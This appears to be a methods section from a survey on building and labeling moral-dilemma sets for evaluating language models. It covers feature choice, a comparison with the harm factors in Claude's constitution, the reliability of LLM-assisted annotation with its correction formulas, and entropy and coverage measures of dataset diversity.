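The principles that Over and Greenberg dropped are harder to interpret, because a principle that matters to people can fail to improve predictions if it overlaps with others or hardly varies across the scenarios. Adding the rule against treating a person merely as a means did not improve their predictions, but this is weak evidence against labeling intention. The rule covers many kinds of disrespect, and most everyday wrongs do not involve sacrificing one person to save others. They also dropped physical pain because it rarely improved predictions once the other principles were included, but it would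 be strange to conclude that people do not mind causing pain.

### Does a feature have to matter morally?

A serious objection to choosing features by their effect on people's judgments is that a feature can sway people without being a good reason for their judgment. Personal force is the usual example. Someone might refuse to push a man off a bridge but agree to drop him through a trapdoor with a switch, then admit on reflection that the difference should not matter. If they are right, a feature set based on human reactions would treat a quirk of psychology as part of morality.

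Aijaz and colleagues distinguish descriptive morality, the code that a person or group actually lives by, from normative morality, a code that all rational people would accept. They choose the normative sense for AI and take their features from ethical theories. Nie and colleagues study the factors that influence people, but they also say that nobody should want models to copy well-documented human biases. They suggest that models should perhaps favor other people's interests more than humans do, since a model has no life of its own to protect.

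The objection is a good reason not to use human responses as an answer key, but a much weaker reason to leave a feature out, because a test can detect an unwanted sensitivity only if it varies the feature. To check whether a hiring system discriminates by name, an employer has to send it applications that differ only in the name, even though the name should not matter. Similarly, if every dilemma in a set uses a switch, the set cannot show that a model refuses whenever the character has to push someone.

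This reply cannot justify the whole list by itself, because it applies equally to the weather, the characters' names and the order of the sentences, and no set can vary everything. Evidence about people helps narrow the choice, since models learn from human writing and may pick up the same tendencies. But that evidence can also miss features that deserve attention. People's numbness to large numbers does not make the thousandth victim less important, and the lack of experiments on reversibility is not evidence either way about whether permanence matters.

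A codebook can therefore include a feature because it changes people's moral judgments or because it ought to. The reason affects how to interpret the results. If a model treats a bruise and a death alike, that is a fault on almost any moral view. If it treats pushing someone and pulling a lever alike, some people would call that a fault and others an improvement on human judgment. Annotators don't have to settle this dispute, because they can agree that a character pushes someone even if they disagree about whether it matters.

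### The harm factors in Claude's constitution

The guidance that developers write for their own models is one source of views about what ought to matter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the document as a crucial part of training. The constitution includes eight factors for deciding how much weight to give a possible harm. The table compares them with the eight features.

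| Factor in the constitution | Closest feature |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Uncertainty |
| Severity, including reversibility | Stakes and reversibility |
| Breadth, or how many people the harm affects | Number affected |
| Whether Claude is the proximate cause | Personal agency |
| How much Claude is responsible, for example if someone deceived it | No close match |
| Whether the person consented | None |
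| Vulnerability of those involved | None |
| Counterfactual impact, or how much difference Claude's action makes | None |

All four features of the harm itself appear in the constitution. This supports including reversibility, for which there is little evidence about people. But the constitution is one company's view, written for an AI system that handles requests, and it includes no measurements of how much each factor should count.

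Three of the eight features have no counterpart among these factors: relationship to the victim, role obligations, and whether the harm is a means. The absence of relationships is unsurprising, since a model has no relatives. Roles appear elsewhere in the constitution in a different form. Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgment than when it follows instructions. They compare this with a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments without being asked than for doing so at the client's request.

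Direct harm in Claude's constitution also differs from personal force, because it depends on whether another person freely chooses to do the harm, not on physical contact. In the constitution's example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in. The illustrative codebook would call both the class and a switch that diverts a trolley "indirect". A researcher who wants to compare Claude's answers with its constitution should split that level in two, according to whether the harm depends on another person's free choice.

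In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page still opened with almost the same text as in January, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a newer version. But Askell and colleagues expect the document to change in important ways, so a codebook that borrows from it should record the date.

Consent, vulnerability and counterfactual impact would be fairly easy to add as features. Annotators could record whether the victim agreed to the risk, whether the victim is less able than most adults to protect themselves, and whether much the same harm would happen anyway. But adding all three, with two levels each, would raise the number of possible combinations from 256 to 2,048. If only one can be added, the best choice is probably whether the harm would happen anyway, given how much evitability mattered in the Spanish study.

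## Labeling features with language models

Labeling a large dilemma set by hand is slow. At 30 seconds per label, the 192,000 labels for a set of 12,000 dilemmas would take one person 1,600 hours. In model-assisted labeling, a language model assigns the labels and people check a sample. This is much faster, but researchers can trust the results only if they know how often the model is wrong, and in which direction.

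### Putting the codebook in the prompt

The simplest method is to give the model the codebook and a dilemma and ask for the level of each feature. But the model may ignore the codebook's definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with three codebooks for political texts. They moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A labeler that followed the definitions would have changed its labels to match. Mistral-7B did so for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the codebook, and kept the original label for 21% to 56%.

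Mistral-7B is small and old, and newer models may follow definitions better. But the problem matters for a features codebook, which gives ordinary words special meanings. For example, a model that relies on the usual meaning of "severe" might ignore the illustrative codebook's rule and apply the label to every permanent harm. A researcher can check for this by swapping the definitions of two levels in a trial run and seeing whether the labels swap too.

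Examples in the prompt help if they resemble the text being labeled. When Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar labeled examples, Mistral's score on reports of political violence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Randomly chosen examples lowered its scores. Taking the most common label among the similar examples achieved most of the improvement, so much of the gain came from the examples' labels. Mistakes in those labels are therefore likely to reappear in the model's labels.

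Clearer rules also help people and models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 models labeled the same texts twice, the second time with better definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the people nearly as much as the people agreed with each other. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

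### One feature at a time or all at once

Asking for every feature in one query saves money because the model reads the dilemma and instructions only once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested the effect on accuracy by having eight models label tweets. For seven of the eight, asking for ten properties at once instead of one changed accuracy by no more than 2.2 percentage points. Asking for 25 lowered accuracy by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano and by 1.6 to 6.1 points for the other seven models. An equally long prompt that asked for only four properties caused no such drop, so the drop came from handling many definitions at once.

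Each dilemma needs 16 labels, which is between the numbers used in the two tests. Dilemmas are also longer than tweets and often require more inference, so the losses could be larger.

A combined query could also make the labels depend on one another. A model that has just written "severe" may be more likely to write "irreversible" next. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* used a combined query and dropped its reversibility ratings because they correlated too strongly with severity. The combined query may have contributed to that correlation. Labeling a few hundred dilemmas both ways would show whether the correlation shrinks when each feature has its own query.

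### Repeated runs

A model can give different labels to the same text, so researchers often run each query several times and take the average or the majority. This reduces random variation but does not correct errors that the model makes every time.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changing the prompt or the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in labeling tasks from business research. They recommend planning for several runs of the same prompt, several wordings and several models. If a label changes whenever the wording does, the codebook may be unclear on that point, and more runs of one prompt would not reveal the problem.

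### Measuring agreement

To check the model's labels, people label a random sample of the dilemmas without seeing the model's answers. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of dilemmas that people and the model label the same way. Raw agreement can be very misleading when one level of a feature is rare.

Suppose two annotators each label 5 of 100 dilemmas "irreversible", but only one dilemma gets the label from both. They agree about that one and about the 91 that neither labeled, so their raw agreement is 92%. But they disagree about eight of the nine dilemmas that at least one of them labeled irreversible.

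Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, both annotators would choose "irreversible" by chance 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would reject it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree by chance 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Having four of the five dilemmas on both lists would raise raw agreement only to 98% but kappa to 0.79. Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more annotators, and weighted kappa counts confusing "minor" with "moderate" as a smaller error than confusing "minor" with "severe".

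Kappa also depends on how common a level is. A labeler might identify 80% of the irreversible harms (a sensitivity of 0.80) and correctly reject 95% of the others (a specificity of 0.95). If half the harms in a set are irreversible, its kappa is 0.75. If only 6.7% are, its kappa falls to 0.61, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same. Its raw agreement in that second set is 94%, barely above the 93.3% for a labeler that never uses the level. MoCa's 70.9% accuracy should likewise be compared with its 55.4% baseline. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each level as well as kappa.

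Agreement also varies with what people are judging. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, three people annotated 100 everyday dilemmas, each focusing on a particular person, such as a teacher's friend who bullies students. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which option would be better for that person (Fleiss' kappa of 0.92). They agreed much less on what the character facing the dilemma should do, with a kappa of 0.32 after reading only the dilemma and 0.36 after also reading the consequences. On that question, pairs of annotators gave the same answer 65% to 69% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random.

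This is encouraging for feature labels because people can agree about the facts of a dilemma while disagreeing about what is right. But it is unusually easy to tell who benefits. For example, reporting a bully is obviously worse for the bully than staying silent. It takes more thought to tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect, so some features will probably have a kappa below 0.92.

### The MoralMoments annotation

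MoralMoments, the set of 135 Reddit dilemmas in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, is a good example of the whole procedure. The researchers had GPT-5.6-luna label each post in two separate tasks:

- Severity, from 1 (trivial) through 3 (moderate) and 5 (serious) to 7 (grave). The prompt told the model to rate what was at stake and ignore who was to blame.
- Affected parties, with any combination of the author, family or partners, friends, regular contacts such as coworkers, and strangers. The model also recorded whether the situation affected a child, another vulnerable person or nobody especially vulnerable.

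The researchers gave the model only the posts, so readers' verdicts could not influence its labels. The model labeled each post three times, and the researchers averaged the severity ratings and took the majority for the other labels. All three runs gave the same severity rating to 98 of the 135 dilemmas, and the ratings for the other 37 differed by only one point.

Three people per task then labeled a random sample of 50 posts. For severity, the reported comparison is based on which post is more serious in each of 68 pairs. The table shows how well individual annotators and the model matched the human majority. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with sensitivity, and a score of 1 is perfect.

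| Label | Average annotator (F1) | Model (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| More severe of two posts | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Child affected | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Any vulnerable person affected | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The comparison slightly favors the annotators, since each annotator's own labels counted toward the majority. Even so, the model was about as good as a person at identifying affected parties and comparing severity.

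The model was clearly worse at identifying vulnerable people. It found every case that the human majority found, but only 56% of the cases it reported were correct. Running it three times did not help, since all three runs agreed on the vulnerability label for 126 of the 135 posts. The model labeled 46% of the dilemmas as affecting someone vulnerable. If 56% of those labels are correct across the whole set, the true figure is about 26%.

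According to the more reliable labels, the dilemmas' stakes vary widely. The median severity is 4, with 19 dilemmas rated 2 or below and 48 rated 5 or above. Nearly all the dilemmas affect the author. Family members or partners appear in 73%, strangers in 22%, regular contacts in 15% and friends in 14%.

The labels also show which combinations are missing. No dilemma that affects a stranger has a severity above 5.0, while those that affect family members span the whole scale. Six of the ten mildest dilemmas involve strangers, such as one about refusing to let a parent cut in line, but none of the ten most severe do. The human check covered the order of severity, not the exact scores, so the cutoff of 5.0 is less certain than the general pattern. Either way, the set can't be used to study how people judge grave harm to a stranger.

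### Dilemmas that annotators disagree about

Researchers sometimes keep only the items on which annotators agree, which gives every remaining item an agreed answer but can change the makeup of the sample. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked two psychology experts how much responsibility or blame people in stories deserved. The experts gave the same answer to 86.8% of 8,800 questions, with an average kappa of 0.826. The researchers dropped the other 1,161 questions, leaving 7,639.

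This removed 17% of the questions about real situations from Reddit and 11% of those about stories written for the study. It also removed many of the intermediate judgments. The table shows the questions about blame in the stories written for the study.

| Blame | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| None | 612 | 592 | 3% |

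Yu and colleagues also labeled properties such as whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Each property's distribution changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, so a researcher who checked only these properties would have missed the loss of intermediate judgments.

The experts were judging blame, but a similar loss seems likely for feature levels such as "partly reversible" and "moderate", because borderline harms usually fall near the middle of a scale. Dropping disputed dilemmas would make the set look more extreme than it was. Instead, a third annotator could settle the disputes, or researchers could keep both labels and count the dilemma as half of each.

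### Correcting for label errors

Even a good labeler can greatly overcount a rare level because there are so many more chances for false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship between the labeled share and the true share:

- Labeled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first part counts the irreversible harms that the labeler catches, and the second counts the other harms that it mislabels. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models:

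- True share = (labeled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model labels 10% of 1,000 dilemmas as irreversible, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. The table shows where the errors are, with rounded numbers.

| | Truly irreversible | Not irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
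| Labeled irreversible | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Labeled otherwise | 13 | 887 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 53% of the "irreversible" labels are correct, which also weakens any effect that a researcher measures with them. If a tested model chooses the cautious option in 70% of ordinary dilemmas and 90% of irreversible ones, the true effect is 20 points. But nearly half of the dilemmas labeled irreversible are ordinary. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's answers, the model will choose the cautious option in about 80.7% of the dilemmas labeled irreversible and 70.3% of the rest, so the measured effect will be only about 10 points.

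But the errors may be related to the tested model's answers. Suppose permanence has no effect, and the model is cautious in 70% of both kinds of dilemma. Suppose also that the 47 mislabeled dilemmas all sound especially grave, and the model is cautious in 90% of those. It will then be cautious in 79% of the dilemmas labeled irreversible and 69% of the others. This also looks like a 10-point effect, so the same measurement could come from a strong effect or from none. Camuffo and colleagues make the more general point that even a labeler with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

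Correcting the share of a rare level also requires a precise estimate of specificity. If the specificity in the example were 0.97, the true share would be 9.1%. If it were 0.90, the true share would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every label of irreversible harm. Sensitivity is also difficult to estimate, since a random sample of 300 dilemmas would contain only about 20 irreversible harms. If the labeler caught 16 of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Researchers can better estimate how many of the model's "irreversible" labels are right by having people check extra dilemmas with that label, as long as they adjust for the extra dilemmas when calculating totals.

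*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to pairs of items from peer reviews, which GPT-5.4 classified as similar or not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of 94 others (specificity 0.968). The researchers corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, accounting for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. They had to assume that the model was equally accurate across all the pairs. In a dilemma set, a labeler might recognize permanent injuries more easily than permanent damage to a friendship, so the human-labeled sample needs to cover a range of topics.

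The formula fails when the labeler is no better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable near that point. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a model never uses a level, no adjustment of its labels can reveal how common that level is.

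### Errors shared by the generator and the labeler

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a dilemma involving an irreversible harm, and it writes about a student whose university expels her. The same model then labels the harm irreversible, although she could enroll elsewhere next year. The label matches the request because the model misunderstood "irreversible" in the same way both times, so comparing the two cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

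Using a labeler from another company is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, the correlation between their errors was 0.19 higher within model families than across them on one dataset, but 0.08 lower on another.

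Among the strongest models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Gemini models (0.40). GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Shared errors make a majority vote less informative than it looks. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

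- Effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The main group had ten judges, created by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts. The judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Strong and weak models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), but combining them did not always help. On one dataset, a vote of the three strong models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger mixed group.

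These studies compare judges with one another, so they do not measure how often a generator and a labeler share a misunderstanding. Measuring that would require people to label generated dilemmas without knowing which level the researcher requested or which one the labeler chose. *JABER* (2026) describes a method for deciding which labels to trust as new judgments arrive. When several judges agree, the method tracks two possible explanations, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias.

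### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Once people have labeled a sample, researchers can use those labels directly in the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference does this by starting from the human labels and using the model's labels to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

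- Estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the full set − model's share in the sample)

Suppose people label 300 of 12,000 dilemmas and find that 7% are irreversible. The model labels 11% of the same 300 as irreversible but only 10% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many irreversible dilemmas. If λ is 1, the estimate is 7% + (10% − 11%) = 6%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the model's labels contain little information, λ should be close to zero, which keeps the estimate close to the share that people found. The formula also avoids dividing by a number that could be near zero.

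Several newer methods get more out of the same labels:

- *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the probability that the model gives to each level, so a harm that is 55% likely to be irreversible does not count the same as one that is 99% likely. This can make estimates of effects more precise.
- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers check labels a few at a time and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are generally unreliable if researchers stop because they like the result so far.
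- *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) allows for mistakes by people too. It uses labels from at least two annotators and assumes that they are right more often than not.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed more, so a high kappa between people does not guarantee that model labels are safe to use.

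When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, they detected nonexistent effects about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised that rate to between 30% and 40%. Correction methods reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. If the effect of reversibility disappears after a correction, the tested model may still respond to reversibility, and the researcher may need more human labels to detect it.

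## Calculating diversity from feature labels

Once every dilemma is labeled, a researcher can calculate how varied the set is. This takes more than one measure, because a set can be balanced on each feature and still lack most combinations of features.

### One feature

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over the levels of a feature:

- Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of dilemmas at one level, and Σ means the sum over all levels. Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when every dilemma has the same level and highest when all levels are equally common. The maximum is 1 bit for two levels and 1.58 bits for three.

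Suppose 80% of the harms in a set are reversible, 15% are partly reversible and 5% are irreversible. The entropy is 0.88 bits, which is hard to interpret by itself. Ecologists, who face the same problem when they measure the diversity of species, convert entropy into an effective number:

- Effective number = 2^entropy

In this example, the effective number of levels is 2^0.88, or about 1.85. All three levels occur, but the set is slightly less varied than one split evenly between two levels.

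Counting levels would miss this imbalance. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) examined two image generators trained on images from 1,000 classes. Both produced all 1,000 classes, but some classes came up more often than others, so the effective numbers of classes were only 921 and 949.

The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare levels. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give the general formula, where q is the order:

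- Hill number = (Σ p^q)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

Order 0 counts the levels that occur, so it is 3 in the example. Order 1, the limit of the formula as q approaches 1, is the effective number above (1.85). Order 2 is 1.50, and infinite order, which depends only on the most common level, is 1.25. A researcher concerned about rare levels could use an order below 1. Order 1 is the best default here because its entropies can be added and subtracted across features.

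It is better to calculate entropy without the "not stated" labels and report their share separately. If "not stated" counts as a level, a set could score as more diverse because half its stories don't identify the victim.

### Several features together

Joint entropy uses the same formula, but p is now the share of dilemmas in each cell. Two other measures help to explain the result:

- Pair coverage = level pairs that occur at least once ÷ level pairs that are possible
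- Total correlation = sum of the features' separate entropies − joint entropy

A level pair combines one level from each of two features, such as an irreversible harm to a friend. Total correlation, which *Multivariate information measures* (2011) credits to Watanabe, is zero when the features are independent and grows as they become easier to predict from one another.

Take three sets of 80 invented dilemmas, labeled for reversibility (reversible or irreversible), number affected (one or many) and relationship (stranger or friend). Set A has ten dilemmas in each of the eight cells. Set B has only two kinds of dilemma, with 40 of each: a reversible harm to one stranger and an irreversible harm to many friends. Set C has 20 dilemmas in each of four cells:

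- reversible harm to one stranger
- reversible harm to many friends
- irreversible harm to one friend
- irreversible harm to many strangers

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each feature | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Joint entropy | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Effective number of cells | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Pair coverage | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Total correlation | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

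Every feature is perfectly balanced in all three sets, so measures that use one feature at a time give all three the same score. Such measures are common. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) has a model label stories on eight properties, such as genre and location, and averages the eight entropies. *Formal Disco* (2026) separately tracks the entropy of each of four features of computer programs.

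Joint entropy does separate the sets. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate synthetic test data for AI agents. A person or a model labels each item with a combination of attributes, such as "museum" and "Austin", and the score is the entropy of those combinations.

Total correlation helps distinguish two causes of low joint entropy. Set B loses two of its three possible bits because one feature of a dilemma is enough to predict the other two. A set in which 95% of harms were reversible, 95% affected one person and 95% affected strangers could also have low joint entropy, but with a total correlation of zero. Set B needs new combinations of levels, while the other set needs more dilemmas with the rare levels. Total correlation is not a useful diversity score by itself, because a set of 80 identical dilemmas would also have a total correlation of zero.

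Set C shows a limit of pair coverage. All 12 pairs occur, but half the cells are empty, and the reversibility of the harm and the number of victims together determine whether the victims are strangers. A single dilemma is also enough to cover a pair. If a researcher replaced three dilemmas from each of set B's two occupied cells with one from each of the six empty cells, pair coverage would rise to 12 of 12, but the effective number of cells would rise only from 2 to 2.8.

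### Why empty cells are normal

Empty cells are weak evidence of a problem. If a generator placed 12,000 dilemmas uniformly at random in the 6,561 cells formed by eight three-level features, about 1,050 cells would still be empty. Labeling both options of each dilemma doubles the number of features to 16 and raises the number of cells to about 43 million, so almost all of them would be empty.

There are far fewer pairs of feature levels than full combinations of them. Eight features with three levels each form 28 feature pairs, and each of those has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 252 level pairs. Even 16 features have only 1,080. A balanced set of 12,000 dilemmas would have about 1,333 examples of each level pair, so a pair missing from a large set is a real gap in coverage.

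Software testers have used this approach for years, because most failures come from interactions among a few settings. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues analyzed over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software. Engineers had designed the tests carefully, but without aiming to cover combinations. The tests included every combination of values for only 82% of the pairs of variables. Kuhn and colleagues also show that a test set can include every value of every variable and still cover only 1/v of the value pairs, where v is the number of values per variable. That is half for two-level features, as in set B, and a third for three-level features.

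In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that missing pairs matter for machine learning. They trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones, and labeled every image with four features, such as how dark it was. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network recognized 49% of images whose level pairs had all occurred in training, but only 18% of images with at least one new pair.

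The result depended on the choice of features. When Cody and colleagues left out one of the four, coverage no longer correlated with accuracy. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, adds that what pair coverage guarantees depends on how researchers divide properties into features. If a codebook merged stakes and reversibility into one feature with nine levels, covering all its pairs with "number affected" would require every combination of the three original features. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between sets labeled with the same codebook. *M³-Test* also judges test sets by the failures they reveal, because higher coverage does not always reveal more failures. No study appears to have checked whether dilemma sets with higher pair coverage lead to better conclusions about models.

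A researcher can make coverage more demanding by requiring more than one example of each combination of feature levels. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) suggests a threshold of about 30 items, based on a rule of thumb from survey research. Requiring several examples also protects against label errors, since one mislabeled dilemma could otherwise make an empty pair count as covered. With 12,000 perfectly balanced dilemmas and eight three-level features, every combination of levels from up to five features could reach the threshold (about 49 dilemmas each for five features), but combinations from six could not (about 16 each).

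Asudeh and colleagues also keep the list of gaps short by reporting only the most general ones, which they call maximal uncovered patterns. If a set has no irreversible harms to strangers, 729 of the 6,561 cells are empty for that reason alone, but the list should contain only one entry, "irreversible harm to a stranger". An expert then removes combinations that cannot exist, such as "reversible death" in a codebook with a separate level for death.

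### Giving credit for partial differences

Joint entropy treats two dilemmas that differ in one feature as just as different as two that differ in all eight. The Vendi Score can take partial similarity into account. Friedman and Dieng's method has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity between 0 and 1 for every two items.
2. Put the similarities in a table and divide them by the number of items.
3. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, which describe how much variation lies in each independent direction and always add up to 1.
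4. Use the eigenvalues as the shares in the entropy formula and convert the result into an effective number.

Researchers often apply the Vendi Score to text embeddings, but it also works with labels. If dilemmas in the same cell have a similarity of 1 and all others have 0, the score is exactly the effective number of cells, as Pasarkar and Dieng prove. Similarity can also be partial. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with colored shapes, which have a similarity of 0.5 if they match in shape or color but not both.

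For the three invented sets, the equivalent is the share of features that match. Set B still scores 2, because its two kinds of dilemma have no matching features. Set A falls from 8 to about 3.5, because most of its cells share features with each other. Set C also scores 3.5, the same as set A, because this version of the score reflects correlations between two features but not patterns that involve all three.

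The average difference between dilemmas is a simpler but worse measure. It is 0.5 for both set A and set B, because the large differences in set B offset its many identical labels. Friedman and Dieng criticize average similarity for ignoring correlations in this way.

The similarity-weighted score is useful when some levels are closer than others, as "moderate" is to "severe". But someone has to decide how similar the levels are, and a different choice can change which set of dilemmas looks more varied. Joint entropy and pair coverage avoid that choice and are easier to check, so they are better as the main measures.

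None of these measures can detect bad dilemmas. Wang and colleagues tried to diversify a skewed set of travel requests by replacing keywords, such as "art" with "sporting". The set's overall diversity score rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but the share of valid items fell from 100% to 82%, partly because a request for sporting attractions could now lead to a question about museums.

### Small samples

If a researcher labels all 12,000 dilemmas, the entropy of those labels is exact for that set. The researcher has to estimate entropy when people label only a sample, or when the goal is to learn how varied the generator's output would be in the long run. Calculating entropy directly from a sample (the plug-in method) underestimates it on average, mainly because the sample misses rare cells.

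Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, compare this method with several corrections. The simplest is the Miller–Madow correction, shown here in bits:

- Corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (number of cells − 1) ÷ (2 × sample size × ln 2)

A generator that fills all 6,561 cells with equal probability has a true joint entropy of 12.7 bits. The entropy estimated from a sample of 12,000 dilemmas would be about 12.2 bits, or 4,800 effective cells. The correction adds 0.4 bits, which removes most of the error.

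With 300 dilemmas, the plug-in estimate would be about 8.2 bits, because 300 dilemmas can occupy at most 300 cells. The correction would add 15.8 bits, for a total of 24 bits, almost twice the highest possible value. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the plug-in method is reliable only when the sample is much larger than the number of cells, and a correction cannot add information missing from the sample.

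Total correlation comes out too high in a small sample. Each feature's entropy is nearly right, but the joint entropy subtracted from the sum of these entropies is too low, so the features look related. In the sample of 300, total correlation would be about 4.5 bits even though the features are independent. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that, when data were sparse, the Miller–Madow correction made a similar measure negative, which is impossible for the true value. It also reports that other corrections failed without such an obvious sign.

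These errors have affected published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is related to the adjectives people use with it. With a better estimator, NSB, the measured relationship nearly halved. For Spanish, it fell from 20.5% of its maximum to 10.5%. The relationship was still statistically significant in five of the seven languages tested.

A practical check is to shuffle each feature's labels among the dilemmas and recalculate total correlation. Shuffling removes any real relationship but keeps the marginal distributions, so a result of 4.5 bits both before and after shuffling would mean that the sample contains no evidence of correlation. Another option is to measure two features at a time. This requires far less data because there are only nine possible combinations of labels instead of 6,561, and for 300 dilemmas the bias in total correlation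 is only about 0.01 bits.

Nearly empty cells cause a related problem. The 196 dilemmas left in *Me, Myself, and π* after filtering each fill a different cell, so their joint entropy would be log₂ 196, or about 7.6 bits, no matter which 196 had survived. A researcher would have to look at single features and pairs of features to find out whether the filter skewed the set.

### Even coverage or real use

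Entropy is highest when all levels of a feature are equally common, so using it as a score assumes that an even spread is ideal. A researcher could instead want the set to match the dilemmas that arise in real use of a model. In either case, the researcher compares the set with a target mix of features, called the reference distribution.

The distance from any reference distribution is easy to calculate. Wang and colleagues compare synthetic data with real data using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each category. If 70% of harms in real use were reversible, 20% partly reversible and 10% irreversible, a set with a third of each would have a distance of 0.37, meaning that 37% of its dilemmas would need a different level to match real use.

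An even spread suits researchers who want to know what effect a feature has. Serious, permanent harms are presumably rare in ordinary conversations, so a realistic set might contain too few to study, even though a model's choice matters most in these cases. Asudeh and colleagues similarly argue that training data should include enough examples of uncommon groups as well as being representative. An even spread also doesn't require knowing how people use a model, which varies between products and over time.

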